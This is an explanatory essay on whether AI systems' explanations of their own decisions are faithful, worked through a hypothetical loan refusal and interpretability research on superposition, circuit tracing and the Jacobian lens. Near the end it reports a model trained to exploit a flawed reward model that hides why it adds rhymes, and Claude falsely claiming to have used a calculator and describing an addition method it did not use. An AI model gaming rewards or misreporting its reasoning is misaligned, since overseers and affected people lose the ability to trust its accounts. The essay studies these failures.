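# Whether AI systems' explanations of their own decisions can be trusted, and why neural networks are hard to explain

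## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainable AI is the study of how to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. This was fairly easy with older programs. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used rules written by people, so it could list the rules behind any diagnosis. Today's best-known AI systems are neural networks, which contain no such list. But many of them can write fluent prose about their own outputs, which a bank or an employer can get at almost no cost.

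Suppose a woman asks an online lender for $12,000 to replace her van. She earns $41,000 a year, owes $9,000 on credit cards and started her present job seven months ago. The lender passes her application to a language model, which returns "refuse" and two sensible reasons: her card debt is high for her income, and she has not been in the job long. If she believes these reasons, she will pay down the cards, wait a year and apply again. She will have wasted that year if the model's refusal was actually due to her address. To rely on the stated reasons, she needs to know whether her debt and short time in the job moved the model towards "refuse", and whether something the reasons leave out moved it more.

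### A program that nobody wrote

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, called weights, rather than on rules that someone wrote. Its basic unit is the neuron, a small sum that has little to do with brain cells. In an imaginary loan network, one neuron multiplies an applicant's income in thousands of dollars (41) by a weight of 0.5, card debt in thousands (9) by −2 and months in the job (7) by 0.1, then adds the results and subtracts 5. The total is −1.8, but this kind of neuron turns negative totals into zero, so it outputs 0. If the applicant had owed $6,000, it would have output 4.2. These outputs are called activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes one input. They differ from one applicant to the next, even though the weights stay the same.

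That neuron is easy to understand. Income raises its activation, and a thousand dollars of debt lowers it four times as much as a thousand dollars of income raises it. A network with millions of neurons in layers is harder to understand because each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. A neuron several layers in receives thousands of numbers that nobody has named, rather than income or debt.

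A language model applies the same sort of arithmetic to text. It turns the words so far into lists of numbers, passes these through its layers and calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers first train the model to continue text of all kinds, then usually train it further to answer as an assistant. Many current models write out reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same word-by-word loop produces the word "refuse", any chain of thought before it and the paragraph of reasons after it.

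Nobody chooses a neural network's weights. Training software first sets them at random. It then feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Because each shift depends only on the error, nobody needs to know what a given weight is for, so training can produce a network that performs very well but that its makers cannot explain. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, compared the process to growing something.

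The network is hard to explain even though nothing in it is hidden from its makers. They can read every weight and activation and change them at will, which is more than anyone can do with a living brain, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Even if the lender sent the applicant all the weights, she would not understand the decision any better.

There is a wide gap between what AI systems can do and what people understand about them. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president called a "generational leap in capability", according to Axios, though that is the seller's description and not a measurement. Anthropic,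 which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, has nearly the same sentence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That may be a little strong, since doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism, but AI systems, unlike aspirin, are used to make decisions, such as assessing loans.

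These admissions date from 2025, and the survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers work up to the middle of 2026, still describes an "interpretability gap" that could widen as models grow. Part of the difficulty is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Some researchers think this pessimism is overdone. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, argued from a preliminary audit of one large open model that its neurons mostly do one main job each. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that this did not significantly change the big picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, the applicant could not learn from a list of their jobs alone which of them combined to produce "refuse".

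### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged other researchers to stop confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness, a distinction earlier writers had already made. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, so it can have either quality without the other.

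In the refusal example, the lender reruns the application with no card debt and ten years in the job, and the model still returns "refuse". The lender then restores the original figures, changes only the address, and gets "approve". (An input altered in this way, to see whether the decision changes, is called a counterfactual.) The explanation about debt and job history was plausible but, on the point that mattered, unfaithful. The model might instead have learned to mark down applications that give the employer's name in capital letters, because that habit happened to go with missed payments in the lender's old files. An explanation that said so would be faithful, but the applicant would probably not take it seriously.

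Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flaw. Likewise, an experienced underwriter might doubt an explanation that the van driver accepts.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a convincing but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. Their example was a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Even a careful reader cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

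It is also not enough to check that people make better decisions when they have the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more often when it was right and do better at their task, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its output.

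Since nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, researchers test explanations for faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. One test is based on prediction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose that a faithful explanation should make an observer better at predicting what the model will do with similar inputs. In their example, two patients' records differ only in age and the model gives them different answers about heart disease, so a faithful explanation ought to mention age. By the same standard, someone who has read the van driver's paragraph should be better at guessing what the model would do with her neighbour's application.

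This is a sensible test, but it is weaker than the definition of faithfulness. Imagine two lenders whose models have agreed on every applicant so far. One model relies on income and the other on address, which in that city tracks income closely. An explanation in terms of income would help an observer predict both models, but it would be faithful only to the first. The models will disagree when someone with a good income applies from a poor street. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that identical behaviour can come from radically different computations, some robust and some brittle shortcuts. Yet Jacovi and Goldberg found that much existing work on faithfulness rests on the opposite assumption, that the same decisions mean the same reasoning.

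No explanation is perfectly faithful. An eighty-word paragraph cannot describe billions of multiplications without leaving something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Omissions are acceptable to the applicant if the missing details would not have changed the answer.

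### Where an explanation can come from

The applicant's paragraph came from the model itself. Such a self-explanation may be a chain of thought before the answer or a statement of reasons after it, and anyone who can read can use it. Its weakness is that the model generates it just as it generates any other text. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs, so real self-examination is unlikely. Mayne and colleagues have evidence to the contrary. In their work, a model's explanation of its own answer helped observers predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. OpenAI takes a middle position on chains of thought. It finds them informative at present about such things as deception, but calls full reliance on them "a brittle strategy".

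Someone can also work out the reasons by experiment instead of asking the model. The rerun with a changed address was a simple example. Better-known methods, such as LIME and SHAP, score each item in the input by how much it contributed to the output. The applicant might receive a list in which her address counts for −31, her card debt for −4 and her income for +12. These scores show which inputs mattered but not how the network used them. Barez and colleagues add that different methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction, which is a problem for an applicant who receives only one.

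An explanation can also describe what happens inside the network. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the activations and connections that produce a behaviour, then test their findings by altering those activations and connections. One of the most complete explanations so far covers a very simple behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and looked for the part that decides whether a string of text in the programming language Python should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They found a handful of connections that could still do the task when the rest of the model was removed. The model failed at the task when they removed only those connections.

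Circuit tracing is still far from explaining a loan decision. When Anthropic traced circuits in one of its commercial models, the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of some tens of words. A lender that rents its model from another company may also have no access to the model's activations, which the method requires.

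A lender can use one kind of explanation to check another. If the scores give the address far more weight than anything else and the model's written explanation never mentions it, the lender has reason to doubt the written explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest going further and having a language model put the results of other methods into plain words for people without technical training. They warn that the language model may omit causes or invent them, so they want a verification step at the end.

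### Explaining and justifying

Explaining the lender's refusal means saying what produced it, while justifying it means showing that the lender had good grounds. People often confuse the two because we usually expect someone's reasons for a decision to both explain and justify it.

An explanation and a justification can easily differ. If the model refused the applicant because of her address, then "because of your address" is a correct explanation and a very poor justification. If the lender has a policy of refusing anyone whose card debt exceeds a fifth of income, and hers is about 22 per cent, the policy justifies the refusal even if the model never used that ratio. An underwriter who checks the paragraph against the applicant's file will find that every statement in it is true, including that she owes $9,000 and has been in her job for seven months. This check tests the justification but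 doesn't show whether those facts caused the refusal. The same confusion can affect the statement of reasons that American lenders must give or offer a refused applicant, since a list of good grounds can look identical to a list of actual causes.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating self-explanations primarily as justifications, meaning arguments that the model can generate for a decision and that a human decision-maker should weigh on their merits. This seems right for a doctor, who can test each argument against the evidence from the patient in front of her. It helps the van driver much less, because she is not deciding whether to grant the loan. She wants to know what to change, and for that she needs the actual cause of the refusal. An excellent argument for refusing people with $9,000 of card debt will not tell her whether paying it off would get her the loan. Herrewijnen and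 colleagues themselves accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

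## Why the workings of a neural network are hard to explain

The lender's network probably has no neuron just for card debt or just for address, so the engineers can't find the actual cause of the van driver's refusal by looking inside and comparing how much each one affected the decision. A typical neuron in a language model responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so the one that responds to card debt may also respond to recipes and to Portuguese verbs.

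*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) counts these mixed neurons as a major challenge to translating a network into steps that people can follow. The usual explanation for them is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A very small example can show how this works.

### Three concepts in two numbers

Suppose one layer of the lender's network can pass only two numbers to the next layer, but three concepts are worth passing on: the applicant has recently moved, does seasonal work, or has a guarantor. The network could give one number to each of two concepts and drop the third. Alternatively, it could give every concept an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet, with 120 degrees between each arrow and the next:

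- recent move: (1, 0)
- seasonal work: (−0.5, 0.87)
- guarantor: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a concept by adding that concept's arrow to the pair of numbers. The next layer reads the concept back by multiplying the stored pair by the same arrow, number by number, and adding the two results.

If the applicant has recently moved and neither of the other two concepts applies, the stored pair is (1, 0). Reading "recent move" gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is correct. Reading "seasonal work" gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5 instead of 0. Researchers call this kind of error "interference". It does no harm here because a neuron that turns negative totals into zero removes it.

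The trick works less well when two concepts are present at once. A recent move plus seasonal work gives the pair (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three concepts are present, the arrows cancel out, and the applicant gets the same pair as one with none of the three.

| Concepts on | Stored pair | Readings (move, seasonal, guarantor) | After the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
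| Recent move | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Recent move and seasonal work | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

How well this works depends on how often the concepts apply to the same applicant. If each applies to 1 applicant in 100, independently of the others, about 3 out of 10,000 applicants will have two or more, and the network will misread those. Dropping "guarantor" instead would make it wrong about 100 applicants. But if each concept applied to half of all applicants, half would have two or more, and the overlapping arrows would cause as many errors as dropping a concept.

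Language suits this arrangement because many concepts, such as guarantors, Portugal and baking, come up in few sentences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022. When the concepts were rare enough, those networks learned to store more of them than they had dimensions (the numbers available to represent them).

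An engineer will struggle to interpret the stored numbers by inspecting them one at a time. The first number is 1 for a recent move and −0.5 for either of the other concepts, so it doesn't correspond to any single concept. The network represents each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many activations, which researchers call a feature. Shi and colleagues caution that a mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition. Neurons can also look mixed when the features don't overlap at all but their directions don't line up with individual neurons.

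Superposition also requires a layer to have more numbers when many features are active at once. If the next layer reads features by simple weighted sums, allowing ten times as many to be active together in any combination requires nearly a hundred times as many numbers. Searching instead for the smallest set of features that could have produced the stored numbers requires only somewhat more than ten times as many. Researchers attempt roughly this search when they try to recover the features.

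### More than one route to an answer

Even a complete list of a network's features would not explain how the network combines them. A person asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas would probably think of Texas and then of Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, handles the same request. It reports evidence of both steps, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". It also reports a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly worked out the answer and partly recalled it from memory. The model's mental arithmetic also combines two paths, one that estimates the size of a sum and another that works out its last digit.

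Parallel routes to the same output make it harder to find causes by experiment. Suppose an applicant's card debt and address would each be enough for a refusal. The model still refuses if an engineer removes only the debt or changes only the address, so she might conclude that neither mattered. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary. They often saw several mechanisms contribute to one computation.

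### Several accounts of the same network

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every alternative. In the loan example, the pair (1, 0) could mean that "recent move" is on at strength 1. It could also mean that "recent move" is on at strength 2 and both other concepts are on at strength 1, since (2, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) + (−0.5, −0.87) also equals (1, 0). The two numbers fit both readings equally well. Most people would choose the shorter reading, which is probably right because the concepts are rare, but they would be relying on an assumption that doesn't come from the numbers.

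Different explanations of the same computation can be compatible. Ameisen and colleagues describe addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a combination of rules of thumb, such as one that favours answers ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how language models represent numbers, and described something like a set of clock dials, each showing the remainder after division by a number such as 10. Ameisen's group thinks the two accounts are complementary, because the rules it found look like coarser and finer versions of the same method.

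A more serious problem is that the researcher's choice of tool can change the causal explanation. Researchers often study a network through a more readable stand-in trained to copy it. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of stand-in on the puzzle "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what?" The first gave a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The second combined these steps into the first layer, and did not show a loop in which Copenhagen features and Denmark features strengthened each other. The group prefers the second kind because its shorter paths are easier to read, but says it carries a greater risk of departing from what the model does.

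Ameisen's group points out that even a stand-in that reproduced every activation on its training text could have learned a different calculation, one that gives different results on unfamiliar text. That would matter for an applicant with an unusual history, for example.

Findings about one network may not carry over to another. Many researchers in this field work from the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal procedures. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) says the whole effort would be "practically doomed to failure" if this were false, since every network might have its own procedure for every task. I think "doomed" goes too far, because a lender could still study the one model it uses, though it would have to start again with each new one.

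### How short a true account can be

The van driver would like an explanation of a sentence or two. It is not obvious that a true one of that length exists.

Results from Ameisen and colleagues give some idea of how much is lost when an explanation is shortened. Their method produces a graph, a diagram of features and the connections between them, for a single predicted word. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of connections, so they prune it to the parts that most influence the output. For one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym, a graph with 236 items scored 0.87 on their measure of completeness. Cutting it to 55 items lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27, still too many for a letter to a loan applicant, lowered it to 0.58.

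These figures come from one method, and a better one might find a shorter description that loses less. Nobody can rule that out from a pruned graph, but I doubt it because short explanations work best for regular subjects, such as the motion of planets. A model trained on a vast amount of text has learned many particular facts and exceptions. The lender's model might refuse an applicant because of forty small influences, none of which would have been enough alone. A short letter listing four of them would be true, but it would give her a poor idea of what to change.

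Other refusals may be simpler. If changing the address reliably turns "refuse" into "approve", and changing other items does nothing, then the word "address" covers most of what the applicant wants to know. Accurate explanations probably vary in length from one decision to the next, so a lender that promises every applicant four reasons will sometimes promise too much.

### Sparse autoencoders

To pull overlapping features apart, researchers train a second and much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. For each record of, say, 5,000 numbers, the autoencoder produces a much longer list of perhaps 100,000, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original 5,000 from that list. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for. In a common version, training reduces the sum of two penalties:

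(error in rebuilding the activations) + λ × (total of the numbers in the long list)

The researchers choose λ, which sets how strongly training favours short descriptions. In the loan example, both readings of (1, 0) rebuild the pair perfectly, so the first penalty is zero for each. For the second penalty, "recent move" at strength 1 adds λ × 1, while the other reading, with strengths of 2, 1 and 1, adds λ × 4. Training therefore favours the simpler reading, because the second penalty builds in the assumption that few concepts are on at once.

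The method produces a set of features without names. To name a feature, researchers usually read the passages on which it is most active and guess what they have in common, or have a language model guess. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists the difficulty of checking these descriptions among the method's limits. Ameisen and colleagues got several names wrong even in arithmetic, where names are easy to check. For example, they labelled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect to do worse at naming the features involved in refusals, which have many shades of meaning.

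Even a good name for a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. Information can be present in a network without affecting the output, just as a loan file can contain a date of birth that the underwriter never looks at. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers strengthen or suppress it while the model runs and see whether the output changes as expected from its name. Shi and colleagues treat this test as a different grade of evidence from a description that predicts when a feature is active, and they reserve the strongest claims for work that includes it.

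The survey also reports that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose feature directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a high score on such evaluations is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

Features can also have the wrong level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues, who used a method closely related to the autoencoder, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, and when they trained a larger set of features, the features were even narrower. Sometimes a narrow feature covers part of what a broad one would otherwise represent, so the broad one represents something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". A lender's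 engineers looking for a "high debt" feature might find thirty narrower ones instead, and each could look unimportant when tested alone.

An autoencoder shows what is present at one layer, but not how the model got from the application to the word "refuse", so on its own it does not explain any part of the decision.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is meant to fill that gap. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an autoencoder but predicts the output of a block of neurons from the activations that go into it. The researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder's features and trace how one feature affects another. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used up to 30 million features. They did not replace the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between word positions.

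The stand-in matches the original only moderately well. For a smaller test model, the stand-in with the largest set of features gave the same most likely next word as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the stand-in's activations exactly match the model's, and then draw the graph. These corrections represent whatever the features missed, and nobody can interpret them.

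The graph describes the stand-in, so it gives only a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas hypothesis by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, while activity in the features for naming a capital city changed little. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that "Texas" is a real step in the model's computation, at least for this sentence.

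More systematic tests had mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence their graphs showed one feature having on another with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put all the effects in the right order. Predictions were reasonably accurate for a few layers after an intervention and then got much worse. The researchers acknowledge that the checks on their published examples were also coarse, since they usually altered whole groups of features and looked at whether the output moved in the expected direction.

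Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a judgement by the people who built the tool, not a measurement. Their published cases come from that successful quarter, and even those are far from complete. The work is also slow, taking a few hours per prompt according to Anthropic. At three hours each, a lender with 1,000 refusals a day to explain would need 375 people working eight-hour days, and about 750 of the applicants would still get no satisfactory explanation. This assumes that loan applications are no harder than the researchers' prompts, although they are longer.

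Because the method takes the model's attention as given, it can't explain why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature that marks text following "(b)", and didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. This kind of failure would matter a great deal to a lender. If a lender's prompt offered "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse", a graph might well omit how the model chose between them.

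By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be the ones that matter. Claude has features that lead it to decline questions it can't answer, and other features suppress them when it recognises a famous name. To explain why Claude answered, a researcher has to explain why the features for declining were inactive, and has to guess which of tens of millions of inactive features to add to the graph. On unusual text, the unreadable corrections can make up most of the graph. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling and Claude refused, nearly everything the graph showed for the scrambled words was a correction term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

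Outsiders can at least try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws these graphs for popular models with public weights.

### Turning activations into words

Some newer methods are meant to describe the contents of a model's activations in words instead of a diagram. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents one called the Jacobian lens, which works with single words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each giving how much one number changes relative to a small change in another. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the model's score for the word "spider" by 0.03, the slope is 3.

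For each layer, the researchers worked out how small changes in its activations affect the activations at the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged these slopes over a thousand passages of text to get a single table, J. To read a set of activations h, they calculate

word scores = W × J × h

where W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. (There is also a rescaling step, which matters little here.) The words with the highest scores are those that the activations would tend to make the model produce, in general and not just in this passage. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J. It works well near the end of the network but often gives gibberish earlier on.

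Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". Halfway through the network, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In a test, exchanging the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", while leaving the rest of the activations alone, changed the answer to "6".

The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step. Exchanging this step produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are larger models. They also checked whether the direction for "ant" already contained a bit of "6". Exchanging the middle step took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer did, as it should if the model uses the middle step to get the answer.

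At any point, roughly 25 of the lens's word directions are meaningfully active, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space. They argue that it matters far more than its size suggests, and compare it to the thoughts a person can put into words. The comparison is about what the J-space does, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

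They also found evidence that some tasks bypass the J-space, which is just as important for anyone who wants explanations. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it only had to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during all of these tasks, but it made no difference to the last one. So a word in the lens, like a feature in an autoencoder, may have had no part in producing the output.

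In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 then failed almost completely on questions with a hidden middle step, but did about as well as before on multiple-choice tests and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Deciding whether to approve a loan may be closer to judging the tone of a text than to working out how many legs a spider has. If so, the cause of a refusal could lie in the nine-tenths that the lens doesn't reach. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space, so a lender would have to run these tests on its own decisions.

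The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, comes out as two separate words. It doesn't show how words are related, so a list with "debt", "address" and "risk" would not reveal whether the model connected the risk with the debt or with the address. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and most lists from about the first third of the network are noise.

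Other methods produce whole sentences, which can express relations that a list of words can't. One places an activation into a prompt and has the model itself describe it. Another trains a separate model to answer questions about activations. A third, the natural-language autoencoder, turns an activation into a passage of text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Gurnee and colleagues note that these methods take much more compute to run and add a risk of confabulation, meaning that the description may include things with no basis in the activations. The applicant had a similar problem with the language model's fluent paragraph, which she had no way to check. A description of activations can at least be tested the same way as "spider", but somebody has to run the test for each claim that matters.

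### Whether the tools will catch up

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can go. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka see a chance to study models as scientists study other complicated things, by identifying small mechanisms and building up from there, though they concede that most work so far deals with fragments. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to early microscopes, which were useful long before anyone understood a whole cell. On this view, explanations of parts of a model are worth having if they hold up when tested, even though most of the model remains unexplained. The spider and Dallas experiments provide good examples. The Jacobian lens also needs little enough computation to use on a large scale, since reading a layer takes little more than one multiplication by a table.

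Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that it will lead to explanations of everyday decisions. Nearly all the evidence on Claude comes from Anthropic's staff, who can see inside it when others can't. The best results also concern questions whose middle step, such as Texas or a spider, is known in advance. Nobody knows beforehand whether a loan refusal has a middle step, or what it would be.

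Making the tools bigger reduces the present failures by some measures but not others. When Ameisen and colleagues trained larger sets of features, the features became easier to interpret and rebuilt the model's activations more accurately. But when the researchers altered activations in both the stand-in and the real model and compared the effects, the larger sets were no more faithful to the real model, and there were signs that they were slightly less so.

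## How a language model produces an account of its own decision

The lender could skip these tools and ask the model why it refused the van driver. The model's input would then be the text of the lender's instructions, her application and the word "refuse", followed by a question that the lender's software adds, such as "What were the main reasons for this decision?" The model continues this text word by word, as it would any other. No separate part of the program looks up how the model arrived at "refuse".

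Suppose the answer so far reads "We refused this application because of the applicant's". The model might give "high" a 55 per cent probability of being the next word, "short" 20 per cent and "address" 0.1 per cent. (These figures are invented.) It learned these probabilities from explanations that people wrote, and lenders' letters often mention high debt but hardly ever an address. Once the software has added "high", the words "card debt" become likely, because the application lists $9,000 of it. The finished explanation will fit this applicant and get her figures right, whatever caused the refusal.

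Now suppose the lender is trying out two models. Both return "refuse", one because of her card debt and the other because of her address. When they are asked why, both receive the same text. If each model bases its explanation on that text alone, and both learned from the same sort of letters, both will probably cite the debt, and the first will be right only by luck.

The explanations can differ only if something from the earlier computation reaches the later words. As the model produces each new word, its attention mechanism can draw on activations from earlier positions in the text, including the position where it produced "refuse". So the information may well be available, but training does little to make the model use it. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict what a person wrote next, and that person was not explaining the model's decision. In the later stage, developers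 reward the answers that human raters or scoring programs prefer. A rater who reads "your card debt is high" usually can't see what produced the refusal, so a true account and a false one that read equally well earn the same reward.

Training can even teach a model to leave the real cause out of its explanation. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring program. The model had read in its training text that the program gave higher scores to poems ending with a rhyme about the poem itself, and it began to add such rhymes although nobody had directly trained it to. The training also penalised any mention of the program's flaws, so the model did not reveal why it added the rhymes when asked. One feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried. When they suppressed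 this and related features after one poem, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A model produces a chain of thought by the same word-by-word process, but writes it before the answer. The chain of thought can therefore affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards, because it is part of the input from which the model calculates the answer. If the model writes "$9,000 is 22 per cent of $41,000, which is above the limit of 20 per cent", later words can depend on the figure 22. If the model had miscalculated and written 12, it might have gone on to write "approve".

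But the answer may not depend on the reasoning. The application is still in the input, so the address could already have been leading the model toward "refuse" before it wrote anything about debt. The model would then have refused even without that reasoning. A reader can't tell from the text whether the answer depended on the reasoning, which is why a few traced examples are so useful.

### A sum, a square root and a cosine

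Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked it to explain briefly how it got there, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

Circuit tracing revealed a different method that used two paths. The first path estimated the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92. The second path calculated only the last digit, but did so exactly. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer without carrying a digit.

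Claude's account is partly right, since both methods use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The arithmetic it describes is correct, but the model didn't get 95 that way. The researchers repeated the trace on the longer conversation and found the same features, so the model had not changed its method there.

They also found the "6 + 9" feature active in unrelated text, such as an academic citation in which the model had to predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with a "9 + 9" feature, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature's name describes what it does. The trace shows only part of the computation, so the model could in principle carry a 1 in the part not shown, but the results give no evidence that it does.

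Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating people, who carry the 1. It had to learn to add "in its head" without such a guide, because people's written explanations don't describe how to add with a network's weights. The same could easily be true of lending. A model could learn from old files which applicants tend to miss payments, and from old letters how lenders explain a refusal.

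Explanations written after an answer do sometimes match how the model reached it. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances" and gave suspected pre-eclampsia as its reason. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before it answered, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of a different illness. This is encouraging, but the model's route to the answer was also the textbook one, so a model that could only repeat textbook explanations would have given the same reason.

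The researchers also traced three chains of thought. In the first, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 for a longer problem. It wrote that it was working from the square root of 64, and the trace showed it doing so. When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, Claude still worked out the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct result, despite some second-guessing.

The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't calculate directly. It gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The trace contained no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that the speaker doesn't care whether the answer is true. They can't rule out that their method missed some computation. For example, the model may have been more likely to produce certain digits because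 cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

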